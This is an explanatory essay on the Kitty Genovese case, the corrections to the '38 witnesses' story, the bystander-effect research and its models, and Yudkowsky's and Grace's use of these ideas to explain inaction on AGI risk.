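# Kitty Genovese, the bystander effect and diffusion of responsibility in AI risk

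## The murder in Kew Gardens and the story of the 38 witnesses

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley stabbed and killed Catherine "Kitty" Genovese, a 28-year-old bar manager, near her home in Kew Gardens, Queens, New York. Two weeks later The New York Times reported that 38 of her neighbours had watched and that none had called the police during the attack. The story was largely wrong, but it led psychologists to study why people fail to help. Writers on AI risk now use that research to explain why so few people act on a danger that many can see.

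The bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to help in an emergency when others are, or seem to be, present. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. Bibb Latané, the psychologist who began the bystander experiments with John Darley, describes it as a feeling that "someone else should or will respond" in *The "Myth" of Kitty Genovese* (Latané, 2014). A person can feel this only after noticing that something is wrong and supposing that others have noticed too, so it matters who in Kew Gardens saw and heard what.

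### The night of 13 March

According to the prosecutors' appeal brief, reproduced in Old Kew Gardens' *Excerpt from Brief Filed by the Queens County District Attorney*, Moseley drove around between two and three in the morning looking for a woman who was alone. He saw Genovese driving home from the bar and followed her to the car park of the Kew Gardens railway station. When she got out, he went after her on foot. According to Rasenberger (2004) in *Kitty, 40 Years Later*, she ran up Austin Street, and she screamed when he caught her and stabbed her in the back.

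The Mowbray, a ten-storey apartment house across the street, had a view of the spot. It was bitterly cold, the windows were shut and nearly everyone was asleep. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) quotes the court testimony of three neighbours, none of whom reported seeing a stabbing. Irene Frost looked out and saw a man and a woman "standing close together, not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Andrée Picq saw the woman lying down and a man bent over her, beating her. Robert Mozer saw a girl on her knees by the bookshop with a man over her.

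Most accounts say that Mozer shouted "Leave that girl alone!", but according to the court transcript at Old Kew Gardens, he testified that he had shouted "Hey, get out of there" or "What are you doing?" The shout made Moseley run off "like a scared jack rabbit".

Joseph Fink, an assistant superintendent and doorman in a building across the street, saw more than any other witness. He saw both the knife and the stabbing, according to The New Inquiry's *Don't Look Now*, but did nothing and went to bed.

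The shout did not much trouble Moseley. He told the police he had a feeling that "this man would close his window and go back to sleep". He moved his car, changed his hat and came back about ten minutes later.

By then Genovese had got to her feet and walked, slowly and unsteadily, around the corner towards the entrance at the back of her building. Almost everyone lost sight of her there. Anyone who reached a window late saw a young woman walking or stumbling alone down the street. Some neighbours said they took the noise for a lovers' quarrel or for drunks from the bar on Austin Street. Mozer had seen the attacker run away, and with the victim now walking, it would have been natural to think the trouble was over. But Picq testified to two last screams after Genovese had turned the corner.

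Moseley found her in a narrow foyer at the foot of a staircase, facing the railway tracks. He stabbed her again, many times, and sexually assaulted her. Nobody in the buildings across Austin Street could see the foyer. The only neighbour known to have seen this attack was Karl Ross, a friend of Genovese's who lived at the top of the stairs and was drunk that night. Ross had heard the earlier screams. He opened his door a crack, saw the stabbing and closed the door. He phoned a friend, who advised him to stay out of it, and then a neighbour, who told him to come over. He left through his window to avoid the stairs.

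Accounts differ on who finally rang the police. Nicholas Lemann wrote in *A Call for Help* (The New Yorker, 2014) that Ross made the call himself. According to The New Inquiry, a third neighbour made it after Ross reached his friend's flat. Charles Skoller, who helped prosecute Moseley, said that Ross rang a neighbour named Sophia Farrar, who called the police and then rushed to Genovese. All accounts agree that Farrar went down to the foyer without knowing whether the killer had left, and held Genovese in her arms until help came. Genovese died on the way to hospital.

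### How the Times made the story

New York had 636 murders that year, and the Times gave this one four paragraphs. Ten days later A. M. Rosenthal, the paper's new metropolitan editor, had lunch with the police commissioner, Michael Murphy. Rosenthal asked about a case in the tabloids in which two men had confessed to the same killing. One of them was Moseley, who was by then under arrest and had also confessed to killing Genovese. Murphy called the Genovese murder "one for the books" and said he was struck by the 38 witnesses.

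Rosenthal gave the story to a reporter, Martin Gansberg, and it ran on the front page on 27 March under the headline "37 Who Saw Murder Didn't Call the Police". Gansberg wrote that for more than half an hour 38 people "watched a killer stalk and stab a woman in three separate attacks". The headline presumably left out the one witness who, in his account, called the police after Genovese was dead. The article, which has been reprinted as *Thirty-Eight Who Saw Murder Didn't Call the Police*, relied on a senior detective, Frederick Lussen, who said that the killer had "three chances" over 35 minutes and that an early call might have saved Genovese.

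Some of the errors began with the police. Detectives had described three attacks to a reporter on 25 March, according to the source notes in Old Kew Gardens' *Kitty Genovese* record. But the Times soon published weaker versions of Gansberg's first sentence. Its follow-up of 28 March said that only "some" of the 38 had witnessed the stabbing. By the trial in June the phrase was "seen or heard", and a court report pointed out the "curious discrepancy" between the detectives' three attacks and the two in the evidence. Anyone reading the Times closely in 1964 could have found much of the correction there, but it seems few did.

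Lemann emphasises the 28 March follow-up, in which a string of experts either explained the neighbours' behaviour or called it inexplicable. He thinks they "transformed a crime into a crisis". In *Thirty-Eight Witnesses*, a short book published later that year, Rosenthal blamed apathy, which he treated as a kind of sickness. At least one rival journalist had doubts from the start. In the 2015 documentary *The Witness*, a former television journalist recalls that a colleague asked Gansberg why his article had not mentioned that witnesses did not think a murder was happening. Gansberg reportedly answered that it would have ruined the story. This account is second-hand and was given half a century later, but it fits the way the article reads.

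Kevin Cook, who wrote a book about the case for its fiftieth anniversary, tracked down a 1964 police synopsis of the detectives' interviews. It had 38 entries, he told Publishers Weekly's *Urban Legend* (2013), but it listed almost 50 people because some entries covered several. He gave the exact figure, 49, in NPR's *What Really Happened The Night Kitty Genovese Was Murdered* (2014). Cook thinks that some "harried civil servant" counted the entries and that the total went from there to Murphy and then to Rosenthal. This is a guess, though a good one. If it is right, 38 was the number of entries in a police summary rather than the number of people who watched the murder, and many of the people listed had only heard something.

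### The corrections

Doubts surfaced in the New York Daily News in 1984 and in the Times in 1995, but had little effect. Joseph De May, a maritime lawyer who lived in Kew Gardens and had started a nostalgic website about it, did the most to change the record. He read the 1964 article and thought it was inconsistent, so he went through the court papers, talked to neighbours, and ran Genovese's route and timed it. In *Kitty Genovese*, De May (2004) reports that there were two attacks, not three, that someone called the police after the first, and that only two eyewitnesses are known to have seen her under attack. He also argued that nobody watched for half an hour, since she was in view only briefly.

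Rasenberger's article presented De May's case in the Times itself in February 2004 and included Rosenthal's reply. Rosenthal stood by the story, including the word "watched", and allowed only for minor inaccuracies: "There may have been 38, there may have been 39". This misses De May's point, which was about what the neighbours could have perceived and hardly about the exact count. Two years later, in American Heritage's *The Myths Surrounding Kitty Genovese's Murder*, Rasenberger put the number of eyewitnesses at six or seven.

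Manning and colleagues brought the correction to psychologists in a 2007 article in *American Psychologist*, drawing on the trial transcript, other legal documents and De May's research. The prosecution had called five neighbours (Mozer, Picq, Frost, Samuel Koshkin and Farrar), three of whom had seen Genovese and Moseley together. No one has produced a list of the 38. They concluded that the evidence does not support any of the story's main features: that there were 38 witnesses, that they watched from their windows throughout, and that they did not intervene.

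They then looked at ten of the most popular undergraduate textbooks in social psychology. All ten included the story, and seven gave it its own box, subsection or picture. Every textbook left the impression that Genovese died on the street, in view of others, and claimed that nobody intervened or called the police until she was dead. Only two did not describe all 38 people as watching from their windows. One of these suggested that most of them heard the attack but did not see it, and the other that only some could see it. A textbook they otherwise admired described the neighbours as standing at their windows "in fascination" for the full 30 minutes. They offer a fairly benign explanation, which is that textbook writers copy from one another and like a simple story that holds students' attention.

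Manning and colleagues' larger argument is that the story narrowed how psychologists studied groups. Writers on crowds had long feared what crowds might do, such as riot or panic. After the 38-witnesses story, psychologists also feared that a group could keep its members from doing anything, and Latané and Darley wrote about the neighbours as a sort of crowd. Manning and colleagues doubt that people at separate windows, with walls between them, were even a group. They argue that because of the story, psychologists came to see other people only as a hindrance to helping, so few studied how a group might make help more likely. Darley himself worked on one of the exceptions, a 1973 paper on bystanders who could communicate with each other.

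This part of the paper is harder to check than the part about the murder. The textbook survey shows what students were reading, but it can't show that researchers would have chosen other questions if the textbooks had been accurate. The early experiments were vivid and easy to vary, and might have led researchers to the same questions on their own. The narrower complaint, that the story was a poor guide to what groups do, still seems right, because the neighbours had so little chance to act as a group.

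*SuperFreakonomics* (2009), by the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner, retold the case for a much larger readership and added that neighbours helped to catch Moseley, which fits poorly with the idea of an apathetic city. *The Kitty Genovese murder* (2010) quotes the passage. A few days after the murder, a man saw Moseley at a neighbour's house and asked what he was doing. Moseley said that he was helping the owners to move. The man rang a second neighbour, who said that the owners were not moving and called the police, while the first man disabled Moseley's car. A policeman caught Moseley on foot, and he confessed to killing Genovese.

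Latané uses the same arrest to argue that circumstances, such as fewer people being home in the daytime, mattered more than the neighbours' moral character. The arrest is good evidence against apathy as a trait of people in Queens, but weak evidence that the number of bystanders made the difference, because the first neighbour could also question the man and check his answer by telephone, and as far as he knew he was dealing with a burglar.

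Moseley died in prison on 28 March 2016. In its obituary, which also ran in the Bend Bulletin as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), the Times conceded that its 1964 article "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived". But the obituary's first sentence said that Moseley killed Genovese "while neighbors failed to act on her desperate cries for help". Roy Peter Clark, writing for the journalism institute Poynter (2016), pointed out that the body of the obituary contradicted its opening, and that the opening is the part that spreads. The obituary also gave Farrar's age at the time of the murder as 70, when she was in her mid-thirties. On 12 October 2016 the Times added an editor's note to the online version of Gansberg's article, saying that later reporting "has called into question significant elements of this account".

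### What still counts against the neighbours

The corrections can go too far. Skoller, who spoke to at least 20 of the neighbours while preparing for the trial, agreed that the figure of 38 eyewitnesses was wrong, and said that the prosecution found only "half a dozen that saw what was going on, that we could use". But he also believed that many people had heard the screams, perhaps more than 38, and that anyone who heard them must have known a vicious crime was taking place. Catherine Pelonero, whose 2014 book defends Gansberg, counts 33 true witnesses from police records. These totals conflict less than they seem to, because Skoller's half-dozen saw something the prosecution could use, while the larger numbers include people who only heard the attack.

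Skoller was certain about what a scream must mean, but he knew how the night ended, unlike a person woken at three in the morning.

The trial record also makes the neighbours look slightly better than they were. Manning and colleagues think it likely that prosecutors called the people with the best view. But the prosecution deliberately left out Fink and Ross, the two who understood most. Skoller's stated reason was that the "horrible conduct" of two uncalled witnesses might distract the jury from Moseley. A count based on the transcript therefore misses the worst cases. For the same reason, the claim in the paper's summary that there is no evidence "that witnesses observed the murder", or that they remained inactive, is too strong, and the paper's own text makes an exception for what Ross could see.

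De May states as fact on his site that someone called the police after the first attack. The main support is a 2003 affidavit by Michael Hoffman, who was 15 in 1964 and later became a police officer. He swore that his father had rung the station to report a woman who had been attacked and was staggering around outside. The police logged no such call. Other residents made similar claims in 1995, when Moseley was seeking a new trial. The claims could all be true, since New York had no single emergency number yet, and even Rosenthal wrote that officers often gave callers "the bitter edge of their tongues". But they surfaced decades later, from people with good reason to want the neighbourhood's reputation restored, and Manning and colleagues accept that such recollections cannot settle the matter.

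Diffusion of responsibility looks like a poor explanation for Ross, one of the two men who knew the most. He may have assumed that someone had reported the first screams, but only he was in a position to see the second attack, and nothing suggests that he thought otherwise. He also had other reasons to freeze. He was drunk and terrified, and according to The New Inquiry, he was a closeted gay man who feared the police at a time when homosexuality was illegal in New York. He did try to get someone else to tell him what to do, but that is different from assuming that someone else would act.

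Fink's reasons are harder to infer, because neither account gives them and the two disagree about whether he left before or after Mozer's shout. In Lemann's version, he went to take a nap in the basement after Moseley had fled, so he could have heard the shout and concluded that another man was dealing with the attack. In The New Inquiry's version, he left before the shout and so did not have that excuse, though he might still have assumed that the screams had woken others.

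The best evidence for diffusion of responsibility that night comes from people who knew much less. Cook told NPR about a wife who said to her husband, "Thirty people must have called the police by now." That is exactly the reasoning the theory describes, but it is a single remark from one household. Most of the other neighbours did nothing simply because they did not know what they had heard.

Latané replies to the revisionists that the real myth was always the witnesses' apathy, and that their number is a side issue. Manning and colleagues agree with him on the point that matters most for psychology, which is that the bystander effect does not depend on whether the story was true, because the laboratory experiments it prompted produced their own evidence. They do not claim that challenges to the story "invalidate the tradition of work on bystander intervention", nor do they deny that bystanders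 sometimes fail to help when they could and should.

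## How the presence of others reduces helping

Latané and Darley saw helping as a series of five decisions. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for it, know how to help, and finally act. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) lists these decisions and the ways each can go wrong. Someone who stops at any of them doesn't help the victim. The wife in Kew Gardens who told her husband that thirty people must have called the police had noticed the attack and taken it seriously, but she didn't take responsibility for calling.

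Other people can interfere with most of the steps toward helping. People in company look around less, partly out of politeness, so they may be slower to notice an emergency. The second step is subject to pluralistic ignorance, in which people who are privately unsure take one another's outward calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Diffusion of responsibility occurs at the third step. The fourth depends mostly on skill, though it is easier to leave a heart attack to someone else if there may be a doctor in the crowd. At the last step, people may be reluctant to act for fear of looking foolish in front of others, which is called evaluation apprehension. The steps overlap somewhat, since the same fear can also stop a person from asking a stranger whether what they see is smoke. But the remedies differ from step to step, and telling people that they are responsible for an emergency does little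 good if they don't think there is one.

### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) wanted to isolate the effect of diffusion of responsibility. They recruited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 of them women, supposedly for an anonymous discussion of the problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. Every other voice was a tape recording, and the experimenter said he would not be listening.

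The first speaker mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he grew louder and less coherent, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing or talk to them about it. Darley and Latané mainly varied how many other listeners the student believed there were.

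Of the 13 students who thought they alone could hear the man, 85% left the room to report the seizure before his voice cut out, about two minutes after he began to speak. So did 62% of the 26 students who thought one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. The average response time was 52 seconds in the first group and 166 seconds in the last. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of the last group did so within the six minutes allowed.

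The students' belief that others could hear seems to explain the difference. Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain it, because nobody could see anyone else staying calm. There was also no audience in the room to be embarrassed in front of, though some students did worry about overreacting. Darley and Latané thought the belief might reduce helping in several ways, which the experiment does not separate: the listeners share the responsibility, they share any blame for doing nothing, and each can suppose that somebody has already gone for help.

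The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané think these students were still undecided about whether to help. Scores for alienation, Machiavellianism and acceptance of social responsibility did not predict who would report the emergency. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference to them. The comparison between the groups suggests that it did, so asking bystanders for their reasons is a poor way to detect the effect.

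The samples were small. In the largest group, 31% is four people out of 13. In another variation, the other listener claimed to have worked in a hospital emergency ward, which should have made it easier to leave the emergency to him. That condition had only five students, all of whom reported the seizure.

### The smoke experiment

In Latané and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the bystanders could see each other. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while smoke came through a wall vent and the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students who were all real participants sat together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, 10% reported it.

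Students in groups took longer to notice the smoke, up to 20 seconds rather than about five, but they almost certainly noticed it later, when it was making them cough. In the groups that reported nothing, people attributed the smoke to something harmless, such as a leaking air conditioner, and no one suggested a fire. These explanations are the best evidence of pluralistic ignorance, since seeing the two other people still filling in the form presumably helped persuade each student that nothing was wrong.

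The smoke experiment does not isolate a single cause as well as the seizure experiment does. Three people in a room may take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, but each may also wait for another to get up or be afraid of looking silly. The condition with the actors gives some evidence for the effect of others' calm, because the actors stayed calm throughout and reporting was rarest there. A simple lack of concern for others is an unlikely explanation, because the smoke threatened the students themselves.

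### Whether anyone helps

Popular accounts often confuse the probability that a single bystander helps with the probability that matters to the victim, which is that anyone helps. The book excerpt on Bookmate, an e-book service, gives 31% as the rate at which the seizure victim got help with five bystanders present. But each session of the experiment had only one real participant, and the other four bystanders were on tape, so 31% can only be the rate at which a single participant reported the seizure.

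Darley and Latané give the formula: if each of n bystanders independently helps with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With five bystanders at 0.31 each, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. The table applies the same formula to the seizure figures and shows them alongside the results of the smoke experiment.

| Situation | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that anyone reports |
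|---|---|---|
| Seizure, one bystander | 85% | 85% |
| Seizure, two bystanders | 62% | 86% (calculated) |
| Seizure, five bystanders | 31% | 84% (calculated) |
| Smoke, one person | 75% | 75% |
| Smoke, three people together | – | 38% (observed) |

In the seizure experiment, each bystander in a group of five was less likely to help than a lone bystander. But because the group had more people who might help, the victim's chance of getting help before the victim's voice cut out was almost the same in both cases. Groups were slower, though, and by 45 seconds the victim had about an even chance of help from a lone bystander and none from a group of five.

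The smoke groups did far worse. If company had made no difference, each of the three people would have reported the smoke with probability 0.75, and 98% of groups would have produced a report. Only 38% did, which is below even the rate for one person alone. The seizure calculation can't capture this failure because it assumes that bystanders decide independently, as the students in their cubicles would have. The students with the smoke were watching each other, and once they had all accepted that it was the air conditioning, three of them were no more likely to report it than one.

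*Bystander Apathy*, an online essay that relies on figures from the smoke experiment, defines the bystander effect as larger groups being less likely to act, "not just individually, but collectively". This was true in the smoke experiment, but it isn't true in general.

### Two models of holding back

Incentives alone can give people a reason to wait for someone else to act. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's sacrifice benefits everyone, so each player prefers that someone else make it. Diekmann links the game to diffusion of responsibility, and it also involves free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the sacrifice to others. But unlike in many such games, holding back is not always the best choice, because a player who knew that nobody else would act would want to act.

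Suppose that N people each gain b if at least one of them acts, and that anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b. Let each person hold back with the same probability q. A person who acts gets b − c. A person who holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. People will choose at random between acting and holding back only if both are worth the same, so q^(N−1) = c/b. Each person therefore holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and nobody acts with probability (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

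Suppose the burden of helping is a fifth of the benefit. A person alone always acts. With two people, each holds back 20% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 4%. With five people, those figures are 67% and 13%, and with 38 people they are 96% and 19%. The chance that nobody acts never passes 20%, however large the group gets, so most of the increase comes from the first few extra people.

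The seizure figures allow a rough check of the model. With two bystanders, 38% of participants had not reported by the time the voice cut out, so c/b in the model is 0.38. The formula then predicts that about 21% of people in groups of five would report, and 31% did. With 13 participants, the difference is roughly one person, so I wouldn't read much into it. But in experiments where people play the game itself, they also volunteer more often than the formula predicts, though less often as the group grows.

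The model assumes that everyone knows how many others there are, that costs and benefits are the same for all, that people choose at the same moment without talking, and that one volunteer is enough. It also assumes that everyone recognises the emergency, so it cannot explain what happened in the smoke experiment. Changing these assumptions can change the result. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of acting falls steeply as more people join in, and if the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to succeed.

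Ng and Clifton's model is based on embarrassment instead. Each person watching, including the one who may need help, has some probability r of disapproving if a bystander steps in. With N such people, the chance that at least one disapproves is s = 1 − (1 − r)^N, which rises with N. Approval is worth 1 to the bystander and disapproval is worth −x, so stepping in is worth (1 − s) − sx on average, while doing nothing is worth zero. One of their examples sets r at 0.12. In studies of money, people typically mind a loss about twice as much as they like an equal gain, which suggests an x of about 2. With those values, a bystander steps in when N is three, where the chance of disapproval is 32%, but not when N is four, where it is 40%. Because people differ in how much they mind disapproval, the share who act falls gradually as the crowd grows.

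This produces a bystander effect from evaluation apprehension alone, with no diffusion of responsibility. Ng and Clifton accept that the data don't show which explanation is right, because most experiments tested only two or three crowd sizes. They point out that bystanders sometimes say they did not expect others to step in. Such reports may be unreliable, since the students in the seizure experiment also denied that the other listeners had influenced them. Their better evidence is that people take fewer free coupons when others are around, even though nobody needs help and there is no responsibility to diffuse.

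### How strong the effect is

The finding that people help less often when others are present has held up well. Latané and Steve Nida reviewed 56 comparisons in 1981. In 48 of them, people who were alone helped more often, according to Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect*. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), a small to medium effect and much smaller than a fall from 85% to 31%. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when helping risked physical harm. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants rather than passive actors, so some of the effect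 in the older literature probably comes from using actors instructed to stay passive.

Fischer and colleagues argue that danger weakens the bystander effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and the alarm they feel pushes them to act. Other bystanders can also be useful if there is going to be a fight. In an earlier experiment by Fischer and other colleagues, which the British Psychological Society reported, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, against 6% of those who had company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%, so the gap nearly closed, mainly because more of the people with company helped.

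*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further and treats the 2011 review as showing that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues' own summary says more cautiously that the effect shrinks as danger increases, and disappears or reverses in certain dangerous emergencies. Ng and Clifton, who compiled 42 studies, also see no clear effect in emergencies. But their charts of emergencies show how often at least one person stepped in, and as the seizure experiment showed, this figure can stay flat as groups grow even while each person becomes less willing to help.

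The best evidence on real violence comes from *Would I be Helped?*, in which Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by 1.10, so ten more would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

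This is reassuring for victims, but it doesn't refute the bystander effect. Roughly a quarter of the bystanders stepped in, and nobody knows how many would have done so alone. Philpot and colleagues also defined help broadly, including calming gestures and consoling the victim, and they counted everyone outside the original pair as a bystander, even friends. The clips ranged from heated arguments to serious violence and were filmed in nightlife districts, where many bystanders had probably been drinking. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* reports that people who had drunk alcohol helped faster when others were present, as one would expect if sober people hold back partly from embarrassment.

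### What weakens it

Letting bystanders see each other's reactions can remove much of the effect. In *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?*, Darley, Teger and Lewis (1973) had pairs of people sit either face to face or back to back when they heard a crash in the next room. Those sitting face to face responded almost as often as people who were alone, while those sitting back to back responded far less often. Even without any discussion, someone who sees another person startle learns that the noise surprised them too, which is enough to undo pluralistic ignorance.

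The effect of other people also depends on who they are. Rutkowski and colleagues let some groups of strangers get to know each other before they overheard an accident. Groups of four who had done so were the quickest to help, and groups of four who had not were the slowest. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a study by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther in which women watched footage of a man attacking a woman. The women said they would be more likely to step in if they were with other women, and less likely if they were with men. A second study found the same pattern in what people actually did.

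First-aid courses often teach people to point at one bystander and tell that person to call an ambulance. The reasoning goes back to Darley and Latané, who wrote that with a single bystander any pressure to intervene "focuses uniquely on him", though their experiment did not test singling someone out of a group. The volunteer's dilemma gives another reason to expect pointing to work. The game also has stable outcomes in which one particular player acts and the rest hold back, so the job always gets done. The players have no way to agree on who will act, and pointing at one person settles it.

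Darley and Latané hoped that people might "better overcome" their hesitation if they understood its causes. Arthur Beaman and colleagues tested this in 1978 on introductory psychology students. Those who had learned about the bystander research were more likely to help a stranger afterwards, although most still walked past. Communicating Psychological Science's *Misconceptions* cites this work as a sign that bystanders' behaviour can change.

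## How the bystander effect entered arguments about AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. People sometimes asked him why, if some existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky answered the question in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

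Most of the chapter is about other biases, and several of them are part of his answer. Nobody remembers an extinction, for example, and in films the world usually ends up being saved. Bystander apathy comes last, as "one possible component". The argument has three steps:

1. Pluralistic ignorance can keep a group looking calm in front of a possible danger, whatever each member privately suspects.
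2. Someone who asks why so few people are working on a risk is also checking how others react before deciding whether it is real.
3. If most people are waiting for an answer to that question, few will act, and their inaction is poor evidence that the risk is small.

Yudkowsky mostly leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. He writes that if you want to know why others aren't responding before you respond yourself, you "may have just answered your own question".

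The smoke experiment gives a rough idea of how weak this evidence can be. Suppose someone outside the room thinks there is a 50% chance that smoke is coming in, and knows that nobody would report smoke that isn't there. None of the three people inside comes out to report any. If each of them would independently report smoke 75% of the time, all three would stay put only 1.6% of the time, so their silence should lower the outsider's estimate from 50% to about 1.5%. In the experiment, however, five of the eight groups reported nothing. At that rate of silence, the estimate should fall only to 38%. Silence is still some evidence of safety, and the argument gives no reason to raise the estimate above 50%.

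Yudkowsky overstates the effect on groups because he gives the rate at which each individual helped in the seizure experiment as the rate at which groups of five helped. The error doesn't weaken the argument much, since the argument depends on the smoke experiment, where groups did worse than people who were alone.

He then warns that knowing about biases makes it easy to find one in any opponent, and so to explain away every unwelcome argument. He advises showing first that the opponent has the facts wrong: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth depends on astronomy, regardless of why people do or don't worry about it. By the same standard, the bystander effect may help explain why people neglect AI risk, but it can't show that the risk is large.

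### No fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the smoke experiment in an argument about when to start work on AI safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks. Some people thought AGI was too far off for useful safety work and proposed to start later. Yudkowsky thinks they were waiting for a signal that would never come.

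Most fire alarms are false, so smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. Yet people hesitate over smoke and walk out when they hear an alarm. Yudkowsky attributes this difference to common knowledge. When an alarm sounds, everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks that people who hesitate over smoke believe they are unsure about the fire, when they are actually worried that the others may disagree.

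Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect no such signal for AGI. Inventions can look distant even to their inventors. In 1901, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. People outside the leading project know even less about how close it is. Milestones don't convince people that AGI is near, because after each one they can conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky thinks that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Some researchers had also said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, which would leave very little time to prepare.

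Yudkowsky also doubts that confident forecasts have much basis. At one conference he asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. He also cites a survey in which researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 121 years under one wording of the question and within 44 years under another. A commenter pointed out that the people who gave the later date had first been asked about individual occupations, and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. That makes the gap weaker evidence that researchers were saying what sounded respectable, though it hardly suggests careful forecasting.

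Yudkowsky's argument depends on pluralistic ignorance and, since so much of it concerns looking foolish, on evaluation apprehension. Diffusion of responsibility plays no part, as nobody in his account leaves the fire to someone else. The 2008 chapter describes both diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance, but its answer to the question about inaction uses only pluralistic ignorance. The difference affects the remedy, because appointing someone to deal with AGI does little good if that person is also waiting to see whether anyone else is worried.

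Yudkowsky advises acting without waiting for the feeling of uncertainty to go away. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes him on the alternative, which is to do nothing "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

### Grace's reply

One reader commented that he felt even more uncertain on hearing a fire alarm than on seeing smoke, so he normally ignored alarms. Katja Grace, who led the survey Yudkowsky had cited, found that many other people did the same. In her reply, published by the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2021) agrees with about half of the essay but thinks it is wrong about how people escape danger, including fires.

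Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone got up to investigate, and those sitting with actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a fire warden did. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all of them in the restaurant. Customers were reportedly reluctant to leave before paying, and this was given as the reason for the deaths, though Grace is unsure how good the evidence is. These cases are a problem for the idea that an alarm creates common knowledge, because if people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that everybody else thinks it is time to go.

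Grace thinks alarms mostly help in more ordinary ways. They wake people up, they are unbearably loud, and in a school or university building they are backed by an authority. They also give nervous people a justification for acting, since getting up to look for smoke because an alarm is ringing seems more reasonable than saying the room smells odd.

Her second point is that people have become concerned about many dangers without any single signal. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition from others, until the 1975 Asilomar conference on its risks. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences prompted bans on the chemicals responsible for the ozone hole, but smaller groups must already have been worried, or no one would have investigated. Hiroshima is perhaps the closest thing to an alarm in her list, but Japan still had not surrendered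 three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

According to Grace, one person usually asks casually whether anyone can smell something. Another says yes, perhaps it's smoke, and somebody goes to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing. Fear of judgment slows this process but doesn't stop it, though she admits that the process doesn't look "obviously up to the challenge" of AGI. Once a few people have left the building, others can join them without being the first, and the people outside may even start to look down on those who stayed.

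She also questions whether the experiments show a bias against caution at all. There was no fire, so the groups who stayed in their seats were right. People also find it just as hard to do conspicuous things that have nothing to do with fear, such as wearing a cape in public or leaving a silent room because banknotes are falling past the window. She calls this general condition being "groupstruck".

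The first of these doubts is weaker than it looks. The students did not know the smoke was harmless, and staying in a room until smoke makes you cough is a bad policy even if it turns out well. The second is more serious for Yudkowsky, because if people mainly dislike standing out, they might be as hesitant to react to good news about AI as to bad news.

| | Yudkowsky | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| What holds people back | Fear of looking foolish, which they mistake for doubt about AGI | Reluctance to stand out, with fear of seeming frightened as one part of it |
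| What happens as AI advances | The uncertainty and the hesitation last until very near the end | Evidence and discussion build up, and concern grows, though too slowly |
| What would free people to act | A signal that everyone accepts, which will not come | Many partial things, such as a few worried colleagues, a survey to cite or rules made in advance |
| What a worried person should do | Act now, in spite of the uncertainty | Weigh the evidence, allow for a bias towards inaction and make it easier for others to speak |

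### What has happened since

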